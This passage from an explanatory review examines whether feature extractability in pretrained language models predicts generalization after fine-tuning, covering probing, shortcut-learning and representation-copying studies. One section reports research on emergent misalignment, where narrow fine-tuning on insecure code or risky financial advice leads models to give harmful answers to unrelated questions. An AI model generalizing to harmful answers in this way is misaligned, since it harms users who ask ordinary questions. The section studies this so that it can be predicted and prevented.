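For functions with one input, the answers were most likely under the roughest assumption. The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, using either correct answers or rewards for accuracy. Both methods made its answers more likely under the smooth assumptions. On rough functions, training with correct answers tended to make the model's answers less likely, while training with rewards improved them.

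The original preference for rough functions is uncertain, because a rough process has a larger σ and so penalizes errors less. Even answers from a smooth Gaussian process looked rough by this measure, and correcting for this made the language models' answers look smoother in some cases. The effect of training is also hard to interpret, because the same reduction in error raises the likelihood more when σ is small. Some of the apparent shift toward smoothness may therefore just be better accuracy.

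Akata and colleagues did not measure extractability either, since they inferred the preference from the model's answers. Their learning curves, which show the error after each number of examples, come close to measuring it, and would give code lengths if the models answered with probabilities instead of single numbers. Researchers could calculate the code length for each of two competing rules and check whether a model adopts the rule with the shorter code when the examples fit both.

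## Do readable representations predict generalization in recent models?

Most experiments that measured extractability used models from 2018 to 2020, while most studies of larger models tested only which rule a model adopted. Several studies from 2026 partly fill this gap by examining what simple classifiers can extract from a recent model's representations. Two of them use such measurements to predict how the model will generalize after fine-tuning.

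Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, had already predicted ordinary task scores from probes. They probed 25 models for seven properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, at each of 12 layers. A linear regression on three of these 84 accuracies predicted the models' fine-tuned scores on six language-understanding tasks, with errors about 40–80% smaller than those of a regression on random numbers. This reduction is probably overstated, because they picked the best of 95,284 possible sets of three with only 25 models to fit. Twenty of the models were copies they had damaged by training on scrambled text, so the probes may partly have measured the damage. A high task score can also hide reliance on a shortcut, as BERT's did on MNLI.

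### New labels for a known relation

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which of the facts a model knows help it learn something new. They took relations that pretrained models already know, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, so places on the same continent still share a label. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the new relation links Paris to "crab" and Tokyo to "zebra".

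They fine-tuned each model on the new labels for some of the places, without mentioning continents. The training sentences describe emblems in an invented novel, as in "The emblem of Italy shows the crab", so that the labels would not be false statements about the world. They trained all of each model's weights for 20 passes through the data, with four wordings for each place. By the end, every model gave the right label for every place in its training data.

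Suppose that Paris was in the training data and Munich was not. The researchers gave the model a sentence about Munich in a fifth wording and checked whether "crab" was more probable than the relation's other animals. The model can only get this right by using information about Munich that it learned before fine-tuning. A model that had memorized each place's label separately would have a perfect training score but would do no better than chance on places like Munich.

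### How the probe measures linear readability

Before any fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how easily a linear classifier could recover the original relation. They ran text such as "Paris is located in" through the pretrained model and recorded its internal vector at the word "Paris". They then reduced this vector to 16 numbers, z, by keeping only the directions in which the vectors for different places vary most. The probe gives each continent k the probability

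P(k | z) = exp(wₖ · z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z + bⱼ)

where the weights wₖ and bₖ are all that it learns. Each continent's score is a weighted sum of the 16 numbers, so the probe can only succeed if flat boundaries roughly separate the continents.

The researchers trained the probe on nine tenths of the fine-tuning places and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times so that every place got a prediction from a probe that had not seen it. They chose the model layer in the same way, using only the probe's training places. They did not use held-out places like Munich in either step. Their measure, "Pre-linearity", is the probe's accuracy averaged over the continents, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. With five equally common answers, for example, a probe that is right 80% of the time has a Pre-linearity of 0.6.

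They also measured *recall*, which is how often the pretrained model itself completes "Paris is located in" with the right continent when choosing among the relation's answers. A model can have high recall for a relation that a linear probe reads poorly.

### Results for 70 relations

Mehri and Schütze tested 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including Gemma-4-E2B and Qwen3.8-27B. Their 70 relations included the city of a company's headquarters and the population band of a town. The table shows the correlations across relations within each model. A partial correlation is the correlation between two measures after removing the part of each that the controls can predict.

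| Predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects | Controls | Correlation, range over 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | none | 0.87–0.92 |
| Linear readability | recall | 0.79–0.86 |
| Linear readability | number of answers | 0.77–0.88 |
| Linear readability | number of fine-tuning subjects | 0.82–0.89 |
| Linear readability | how often the subjects occur in text | 0.85–0.91 |
| Linear readability | all four | 0.70–0.82 |
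| Recall | none | 0.63–0.74 |
| Recall | linear readability | 0.40–0.58 |

Without controls, linear readability accounts for about 76–85% of the between-relation variance in generalization. Recall is a weaker predictor, and much of its correlation with generalization arises because well-recalled relations also tend to be linearly readable.

Arbitrary design choices hardly affected the correlation. In the smallest model, MiniCPM5-2B-Base, it was between 0.91 and 0.93 when the labels came from any of 13 other categories, such as artifacts, events and locations. Two further runs with new random labels and seeds gave 0.93 and 0.92.

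Recall's weaker result suggests that models don't mostly solve the task by first recalling that Munich is in Europe and then looking up Europe's label. If they did, recall should predict generalization best. Fine-tuning may instead attach "crab" directly to the part of the representation where European places lie, which works only if those places lie close together.

However, the predictor and the outcome involve nearly the same task, as with the MDL of Lovering and colleagues' target features. The probe learns to sort places by continent, and the fine-tuned model learns from the same places to sort them into the same groups under different names. If a few examples are not enough to identify the groups, both will do badly, so some correlation is unsurprising, though the probe is much simpler than the model and never sees the new labels or the sentences about the novel.

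### What the wrong answers have in common

The correlations compare whole relations, but the researchers also checked errors on individual places. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, they can translate this back to "Asia" and check whether Asia was among the probe's three most probable continents for Munich. They did this for all 37,571 errors and compared the probe's guesses with other explanations, including the three answers that the pretrained model rated highest. When several explanations gave the same wrong answer, the researchers split the credit equally among them.

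The researchers attributed 21.5% of the errors to the probe's guesses, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled each model's wrong answers among the places it got wrong. They attributed 11.5% to the pretrained model's own top answers, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe's guesses therefore account for more of the errors than chance would predict, and more than recall does, but still only about a fifth of them.

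### How this differs from a choice between two features

These results concern whether a model generalizes, while Lovering and colleagues asked which of two features it uses.

| | Lovering and colleagues | Mehri and Schütze |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels fit | a surface cue and a target feature | one known relation |
| Outcome | whether the model stops following the cue | accuracy on new subjects |
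| What the probe changes | all the model's weights | nothing in the model |
| Measure | bits needed for each feature | accuracy of a linear classifier |
| Size of the study | 20 pairs of features, 5 models | 70 relations, 11 models |

The training data in the new study fit more than one rule, since a model can memorize each place's label or sort places by continent. But no surface cue also predicts the labels of new places. A relation that is readable enough to generalize well by itself could still lose to an easier cue.

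Researchers could add this competition using the relations Mehri and Schütze built from a shared pool of 300 towns. They could train a model only on towns whose latitude band and population band give the same label, then test it on towns where the two bands give different labels. If linear readability works like relative extractability, the model should label the test towns by whichever band is easier to read with the probe.

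Accuracy is a better predictor here than it was for Lovering and colleagues, whose models learned nearly every feature with high accuracy. Mehri and Schütze's probe has only 16 inputs and sometimes only a few dozen examples, so its accuracy also reflects how easy the relation is to learn. That accuracy is roughly one point on the learning curve that MDL sums.

Linear probes have predicted generalization less well in other settings, including the LessWrong experiments with competing features. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) mainly tested interventions on representations, but they also compared 278 small models that differed only in random seed. The top 10% by probe results included only 7 of the 15 models that generalized best. A linear probe can also miss information that a network uses. A deep network can reach high training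 accuracy through its nonlinear layers even when its final representation has poor linear structure (*Two Speeds of Learning*, 2026).

### How readable is grammar in current models?

Lovering and colleagues' target features were grammatical, and two 2026 studies measured how well linear probes can read grammaticality from newer models. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an especially simple probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of grammatical sentences, μ₁, and of ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and took the difference:

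θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe labels a sentence grammatical if θ · x > 0, where x is the sentence's centered vector. Li and Kim fitted it on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, which cover phenomena such as agreement and words like "ever". They counted a probe as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than one fitted on shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points.

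By this standard, the probe succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Larger models generally had higher success rates, but the probe could succeed without high accuracy. In English tests on five of the strongest models, average accuracy was about 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

The probe might have detected improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. To check, Li and Kim fitted it on grammatical sentences with low probability and ungrammatical sentences with high probability. The probe's average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 points for any model. Probes fitted on one kind of error often worked on others, which suggests that the larger models represent grammaticality partly as a single general property.

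The modest accuracy may be due more to the probe than to the models. Li and Kim used only the final layer and did not train the probe to minimize its errors. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes on the best layer of each of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They created ungrammatical training examples by inserting, deleting or shuffling words in ordinary sentences. The probes still distinguished real grammatical errors in three English test sets better than the models' sentence probabilities did.

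These English probes also worked to some extent in other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe ranked a randomly chosen acceptable Swedish sentence above an unacceptable one 83% of the time, while sentence probability did so 66% of the time.

A general representation of grammaticality could help a model with a task like the "often" sentences, where the correct label is acceptability, because the model would not need to learn from scratch that agreement matters. But an opening word is probably still much easier to read than grammaticality, and neither study measured a surface cue or fine-tuned a model. Their results therefore suggest that target features become easier to extract in larger models, but not that they become easier to extract relative to surface cues.

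### Predicting which answers become harmful

Models can also generalize too broadly from their fine-tuning data. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, a model may give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The training data fit both a narrow rule (give harmful financial advice) and a broad one (give harmful answers in general), so which rule the model learns again depends on its inductive bias.

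The harm is uneven across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict it. They ran each test question through the model and recorded an activation vector aᵢ from the last layer. They then measured how strongly it pointed along each of 150 random directions dⱼ:

vᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · dⱼ)²

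After fine-tuning the model, the researchers had it answer each question 50 or 100 times, and a language model judge scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). They then fit a Lasso regression, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, to predict the average score from the 150 values, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting.

The table shows R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression predicted. The ranges cover activations from the last word and activations averaged over the whole question, from either the pretrained model or the version trained to follow instructions.

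| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | R² | Typical error | Typical error when always predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 everyday questions | 0.39–0.44 | 20–21 points | about 26 points |
| Risky financial advice | 320 questions about harmful topics | 0.46–0.52 | 16–18 points | 24 points |
| Insecure code | 320 questions about harmful topics | 0.22–0.38 | 19–21 points | 24 points |

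When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions, R² fell to about zero, so the predictions are not due to chance. They still leave about half or more of the variation unexplained.

Like Mehri and Schütze's study, this one uses the model before fine-tuning to predict how it will generalize afterward. But the regression is trained on the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, whereas linear readability and MDL use no results from the fine-tuning run they predict. The regression also does not measure how easily the model could learn the narrow or the broad rule. The activations may mainly reflect a question's topic, and questions about money could be more likely to get harmful answers after training on bad financial advice.

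Measuring the two rules would test the original hypothesis more directly. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. That would fit the idea that a model adopts the more extractable rule.

Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of each test question's activation lay in the directions in which the training questions' activations varied most. When this overlap was greater, the test question's activation tended to change in ways more similar to the changes for the training questions. In a middle layer, at the last word of each question, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. However, these are changes in the model's representations, not in its answers.

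In these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned only two models, both 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The scores may also depend on the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. They found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways, which a single harmlessness score would not show.

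## Does extractability cause a feature to be used?

Lovering and colleagues found that models tend to adopt the feature that is easier to extract, but they note that they did not establish causation. A third factor could make a feature both easy to extract and likely to be used. For example, if a feature often matters in pretraining text, that might have both effects, for separate reasons. In that case, making a feature easier to extract by some other means would not change which rule the model learns.

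### Changing extractability before fine-tuning

Lovering and colleagues suggest using *intermediate training* to test whether extractability causes a feature to be used. A researcher would first train the model on another task that makes one of the features easier to extract, then fine-tune it as before. They cite work by Merchant and colleagues suggesting that training on parsing might make syntactic features easier to extract.

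For the "often" sentences, one could train one copy of BERT on parsing and another, for equally long, on a task unrelated to either feature, then measure the MDL of both features in each copy and fine-tune both copies on the same data. If extractability is a cause, the copy trained on parsing should need fewer counterexamples. But training on parsing might also teach a model to use structure in its answers, as well as making structure easier to extract. A third copy, trained to detect opening words, would help check this because it should need more counterexamples than the other two.

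Lindemann and colleagues intervened in this way by training T5 further on syntactic transformations, but they did not use ambiguous data, so their experiment could not test which of two rules the model would learn.

*CausaLM* (2020) used intermediate training for the opposite purpose, to remove a concept from BERT. The paper trained BERT further against an adversary, a component trained to detect the concept in BERT's representation, until the representation no longer depended on the concept. It then compared a classifier built on this altered BERT with one built on the ordinary version. The size of the concept's effect is the sum of the absolute changes in the average class probabilities. If the averages for three classes change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

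Removing one concept can damage others that tend to occur with it. For example, the choice of adjectives in political commentary depends on which politician the text is about, so a model that loses information about adjectives may lose information about the politician too. Researchers using the *CausaLM* method therefore also choose a control concept that the representation should keep. According to Belinkov, the method accurately estimates how much a property affects a fine-tuned model.

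However, completely removing a feature is a weak test of the extractability hypothesis. No model can use a feature it cannot detect, whereas Lovering and colleagues' claim is about features that a model can detect more or less easily. Belinkov also describes an experiment that suggests caution about probes. Researchers randomized the weights of particular layers before fine-tuning and found a discrepancy between the features that probes detected well and those that mattered for fine-tuning.

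### How an easier feature can win

A small example shows how extractability could cause a model to choose a feature. Let the cue s and the target t each be +1 or −1, and let the correct label be y = t. A logistic regression classifier receives the cue at twice the scale of the target, as the pair (2s, t), and computes the score

z = 2s·wₛ + t·wₜ

It predicts +1 if z is positive and −1 if z is negative. Training starts with both weights at zero and lowers the loss log(1 + e^(−yz)) by gradient descent.

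The larger scale makes the cue easier to learn. Each step would initially change the score of a classifier with only the cue four times as much as that of a classifier with only the target, because the scale affects both the size of the weight update and the weight's effect on the score.

In ambiguous data, s = t = y for every example. With learning rate η, each step then changes the weights by

Δ(wₛ, wₜ) = η · (2, 1) / (1 + e^(yz))

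Every update has the same direction, so the weights always stay in the proportion 2 to 1. Call them 2a and a. On a test example where the features conflict, with s = +1 and t = −1, the score is

z = 2·2a − 1·a = 4a − a = 3a

The cue contributes 4 and the target −1, in units of a, so the classifier follows the cue. More training on the same data increases a but never changes which feature the classifier follows. If we reduce the cue's scale from 2 to 0.5 and change nothing else, the contributions become 0.25 and −1, and the classifier follows the target. In this example, the scale of the features causes the classifier to follow one rather than the other.

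### Why the outcome depends on training time

Now let a share p of the training examples be counterexamples, with s = −t. Write u = 2wₛ for the cue's contribution to the score and v = wₜ for the target's. The score in favor of the correct label is v + u on ambiguous examples and v − u on counterexamples. With σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m), the two contributions change at the rates

u′ = 4[(1 − p) σ(−(v + u)) − p σ(−(v − u))]

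v′ = (1 − p) σ(−(v + u)) + p σ(−(v − u))

At the start, both σ terms are 1/2, so u grows at the rate 2(1 − 2p) and v at the rate 1/2. The cue's term, u, therefore grows faster at first whenever p is below 3/8 (37.5%). For a cue with scale k, the limit is (1 − 1/k²)/2, so an easier cue requires more counterexamples to keep u from initially growing faster than v.

The cue's lead is temporary. The classifier soon becomes confident on the ambiguous examples, and their σ term shrinks toward zero. It still gets the counterexamples wrong, so their term stays above 1/2. Eventually the few counterexamples influence the updates more than all the other examples together. The cue's contribution then falls while the target's keeps growing, and once v exceeds u, the classifier labels the counterexamples correctly. The table shows how long this takes with a learning rate of 0.1 when every step uses the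 whole dataset.

| Share of counterexamples | Steps until the classifier labels them correctly |
|---|---|
| 0% | never |
| 0.1% | about 18,000 |
| 1% | about 1,400 |
| 10% | about 90 |
| 40% | 1 |

The required counterexample rate therefore depends on when training stops. The lowest rate in the table that works is 10% after 500 steps, 1% after 5,000 and 0.1% after 20,000. In principle, any rate above zero is enough if training lasts long enough. This is another reason not to compare thresholds between studies with different training lengths.

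### Where the example stops applying

The example has no noise or hidden layers, and a single number stands in for extractability. Unlike in a language model, training cannot change how the features are represented.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied a less simplified case, using data generated from two noisy features. The experiments separately varied the features' *predictivity* (how often a feature gives the right label) and *availability* (controlled mainly through scale). Networks with hidden layers relied on the more available feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and sometimes preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

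Linear models, by contrast, were nearly unbiased, a different result from the example above because the data differ. When two features are noisy and only partly correlated, a linear classifier has a single best solution, and rescaling an input only rescales its weight. When the features are perfectly correlated, infinitely many solutions fit, and the scale determines which one gradient descent reaches. Hermann and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that scale biases networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type, but not linear networks. Their proof compares predictions over the training distribution, so it does not cover test examples where features that were perfectly correlated in training disagree.

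Hermann and colleagues also changed availability in photographs. Image classifiers that recognize types of bird often rely on the background, such as water or land. When the researchers shrank the background or removed its color, the classifiers recognized more birds correctly in pictures where the background suggested the wrong type. This is causal evidence that availability matters, but the experiment changed the images, whereas Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis is about differences that pretraining creates.

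A 2026 analysis limits the example in another way. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on clustered data, using a theory that describes very wide networks by how fast they learn each direction in the data. Directions that correspond to large clusters, such as the many examples that share a shortcut, are learned faster. They also keep more influence after training, provided that examples vary within each cluster. If a feature's cluster has a share π of the data and its center lies at distance m from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters, the size of the feature's final weight is

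w = πm / (V + πm²)

under squared-error loss, when the cluster centers are at right angles to each other. For small V this is about 1/m, so a larger feature ends up with a smaller weight. In the two-feature example, the larger feature got the larger weight. How quickly a network learns a feature is therefore not always a good guide to how much weight the feature has in the end.

### Do language models learn shortcuts first?

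If language models behave like the two-feature classifier, they should learn easy cues early and the intended rule later. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* with pairs of questions about short passages. In one dataset, the easy version of a "who" question comes with a passage that names only one person. In the hard version, the passage names several people, and the model has to recognize that one of its sentences paraphrases the question.

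BERT reached an F1 score of 90% on its training set after 250 steps when trained on the easy versions alone, and after 350 when trained on the hard versions alone. The researchers also blocked part of BERT's last layer to see how much of it each version required. BERT reached 91% with 96 units on the easy versions but needed 384 on the hard ones.

In mixed training, scores on easy questions rose first. With 10% easy questions, the gap between the easy and hard scores of BiDAF, an older reading model, peaked at 27 points, then shrank to 24 as the model improved on hard questions. With 90% easy questions, its scores on hard questions barely moved for about 800 steps after the early rise. By the end of training, BiDAF scored 69% on hard questions if it had trained only on hard questions, and 55% if 90% of its training questions were easy.

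The order of learning fits the derivation, but it is weak evidence that the models learned the shortcut, because the easy versions, as with Shinoda and colleagues' questions, are probably easier even for a model that ignores the shortcut.

### Replacing a model's representation

Yang and Park (November 2026) intervened on representations directly. They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known coordinates and pretrained small transformers on statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the coordinates, so they could learn the map only from the statements. Yang and Park pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

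They then fine-tuned each model on a new task: giving the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test examples combined cities from both groups. A model could fit the training data with a separate map for each group, but it needed a single map for the test.

The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Most models, including ones that failed the test, did well on new examples of the kind used in training, with a median accuracy of 0.89. The pretraining seed affected test accuracy more than randomness in fine-tuning did. It accounted for 74% of the variance in a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times.

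To test whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park gave some models the correct one. Whenever a city appeared during pretraining or fine-tuning, they added a vector computed from its true coordinates to the model's internal activations. Average test accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so that each city still had a consistent vector but the map was wrong, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The improvement therefore depended on the correct geometry, although these models were given information that the others had to learn.

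A second experiment copied what one model had learned into another. The researchers trained a poor model so that its activations h in the fifth of six layers moved closer to those of a good model, the teacher, by adding this penalty to its loss:

L = ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ_teacher)‖²

For comparison, they trained the same poor model to imitate the teacher's predictions instead. The table shows the test accuracy of two poor models after fine-tuning.

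| What the poor model received | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The teacher's behavior | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The teacher's representation, before fine-tuning only | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| The teacher's representation, before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the teacher's representation helped, and better teachers produced better students. Across 274 teachers, the student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's accuracy in a version of fine-tuning that limits changes to the representation. Copying the teacher's behavior did not help, even though it made the models' predictions more similar to the teacher's.

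The third row of the table is closest to the test that Lovering and colleagues proposed, because the intervention there ends before fine-tuning begins. That intervention brought little lasting improvement. Model A reached 0.20 during fine-tuning but then fell to 0.13, though each figure in the row comes from a single run. The large gains came only when the researchers kept pulling the model toward the teacher throughout fine-tuning, which changes how the model learns as well as where it starts.

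The reason seems to be that ordinary fine-tuning often overwrites the representation. The weights of models that failed the test had tended to change more. When Yang and Park limited how fast the representation could change, models with poor representations could no longer fit even the training task well, while those with good ones learned it and generalized.

### The same intervention in Pythia

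Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of open language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts about where people live and which country each city is in. For some people, the training data also included questions that combine two facts, such as "Which country does X live in?" They then tested the models on the same kind of question about the other people.

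The weakest of the smaller models scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping its tenth layer close to its own earlier state raised this to 0.256, and pulling the layer toward that of a stronger model raised it to 0.403. For the larger models, every run with a teacher beat every run without one in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, teacher, strength and deep layer tested. Copying from early layers did not help, and pulling strongly on middle layers of the larger model did worse than the control. Imitating the teacher's predictions again left test accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

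These results are good evidence that a model's representation affects how it generalizes, but weaker evidence about extractability, because Yang and Park could not identify which property of the representation matters. In the world of cities, they fitted a linear probe to read the answer to the new task from each model before fine-tuning. The probe's results correlated only weakly with test accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (0.32), less strongly than pretraining loss did (−0.41). When changes to the representation were limited, the probe's correlation was 0.64. Simple summaries of the geometry, such as how well a probe could read the coordinates, did worse, with correlations of at most 0.16 in absolute value.

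Like Mehri and Schütze's study, both experiments concern how well a model extends a rule to new cases. Neither included a surface cue that competes with the intended rule. Yang and Park could add one by putting a symbol that gives away the answer into the training examples. If copying a good representation then made models rely less on the symbol, this would support a causal version of Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis much more directly.

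### When a cue becomes easier to read but matters less

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that known shortcuts became easier to extract from BERT models trained to rely less on them. This seems to contradict the hypothesis.

The training methods use a second, weak model that learns the shortcut. One method, debiased focal loss, then gives less weight to training examples that the weak model already gets right:

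L = −(1/N) Σ (1 − p_b)^γ log p_m

Here p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label, and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and a weight of 0.64 if that probability is 0.2. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the shortcut does not solve.

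After training each model, Mendelson and Belinkov froze it and trained a linear probe to detect whether a sentence pair from MNLI has full word overlap. They report *compression*, the number of bits the labels would take without a classifier divided by the number they take with the probe. With a compression of 4, for example, 1,000 labels take 250 bits instead of 1,000. Higher compression means that word overlap is easier to extract. The table shows some of their results, with accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer.

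| Model | Compression for word overlap | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% |
| Product of experts, small weak model | 3.6 | 64% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model | 4.8 | 75% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract, and every debiasing method made it easier still while reducing the errors. Raising γ from 1 to 4 increased extractability further. Across three datasets and three types of shortcut, compression correlated positively with improvement on difficult examples in six of seven comparisons (0.29 to 0.76) and negatively in the other (−0.26), though each comparison covers only six to eight models. But on SNLI, an older dataset similar to MNLI, two methods improved accuracy on HANS while leaving overlap slightly harder to extract than after ordinary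 fine-tuning.

This need not contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability in the pretrained model to predict what fine-tuning would do. Mendelson and Belinkov measured it after fine-tuning, when the training method had already changed both the representation and the model's answers. In the two-feature example, the cue has a scale of 2 before and after training. With enough counterexamples and training, the classifier learns to follow the target, but a probe could read the cue from the input as easily as before.

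A model may even need to detect a cue to handle it correctly. For example, it could learn to check word order more carefully when all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Such a model would represent overlap clearly and still answer correctly when overlap is misleading. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test for this but note that easier access to the cue is not necessarily harmful.

The debiasing methods also changed how useful the cue was during training, much as counterexamples do. Lovering and colleagues expect a model to stop using even an easy cue when the evidence against it is strong enough. The two studies also used different probes. Mendelson and Belinkov kept the model's weights frozen, while Lovering and colleagues updated all of them.

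Their result does show that a feature's extractability alone can't tell us how much a fine-tuned model relies on it. It also suggests a way to run the missing test. Debiasing is a form of intermediate training that makes word overlap easier to extract from BERT. If someone then fine-tuned the debiased model on a new task with ambiguous data, with overlap as the cue, Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis would predict that it relies on overlap more than an ordinary BERT fine-tuned on MNLI does. But debiasing might instead have taught the model to rely less on overlap even in new tasks. Comparing how many counterexamples each model needs to stop relying on overlap would help show which effect is stronger.
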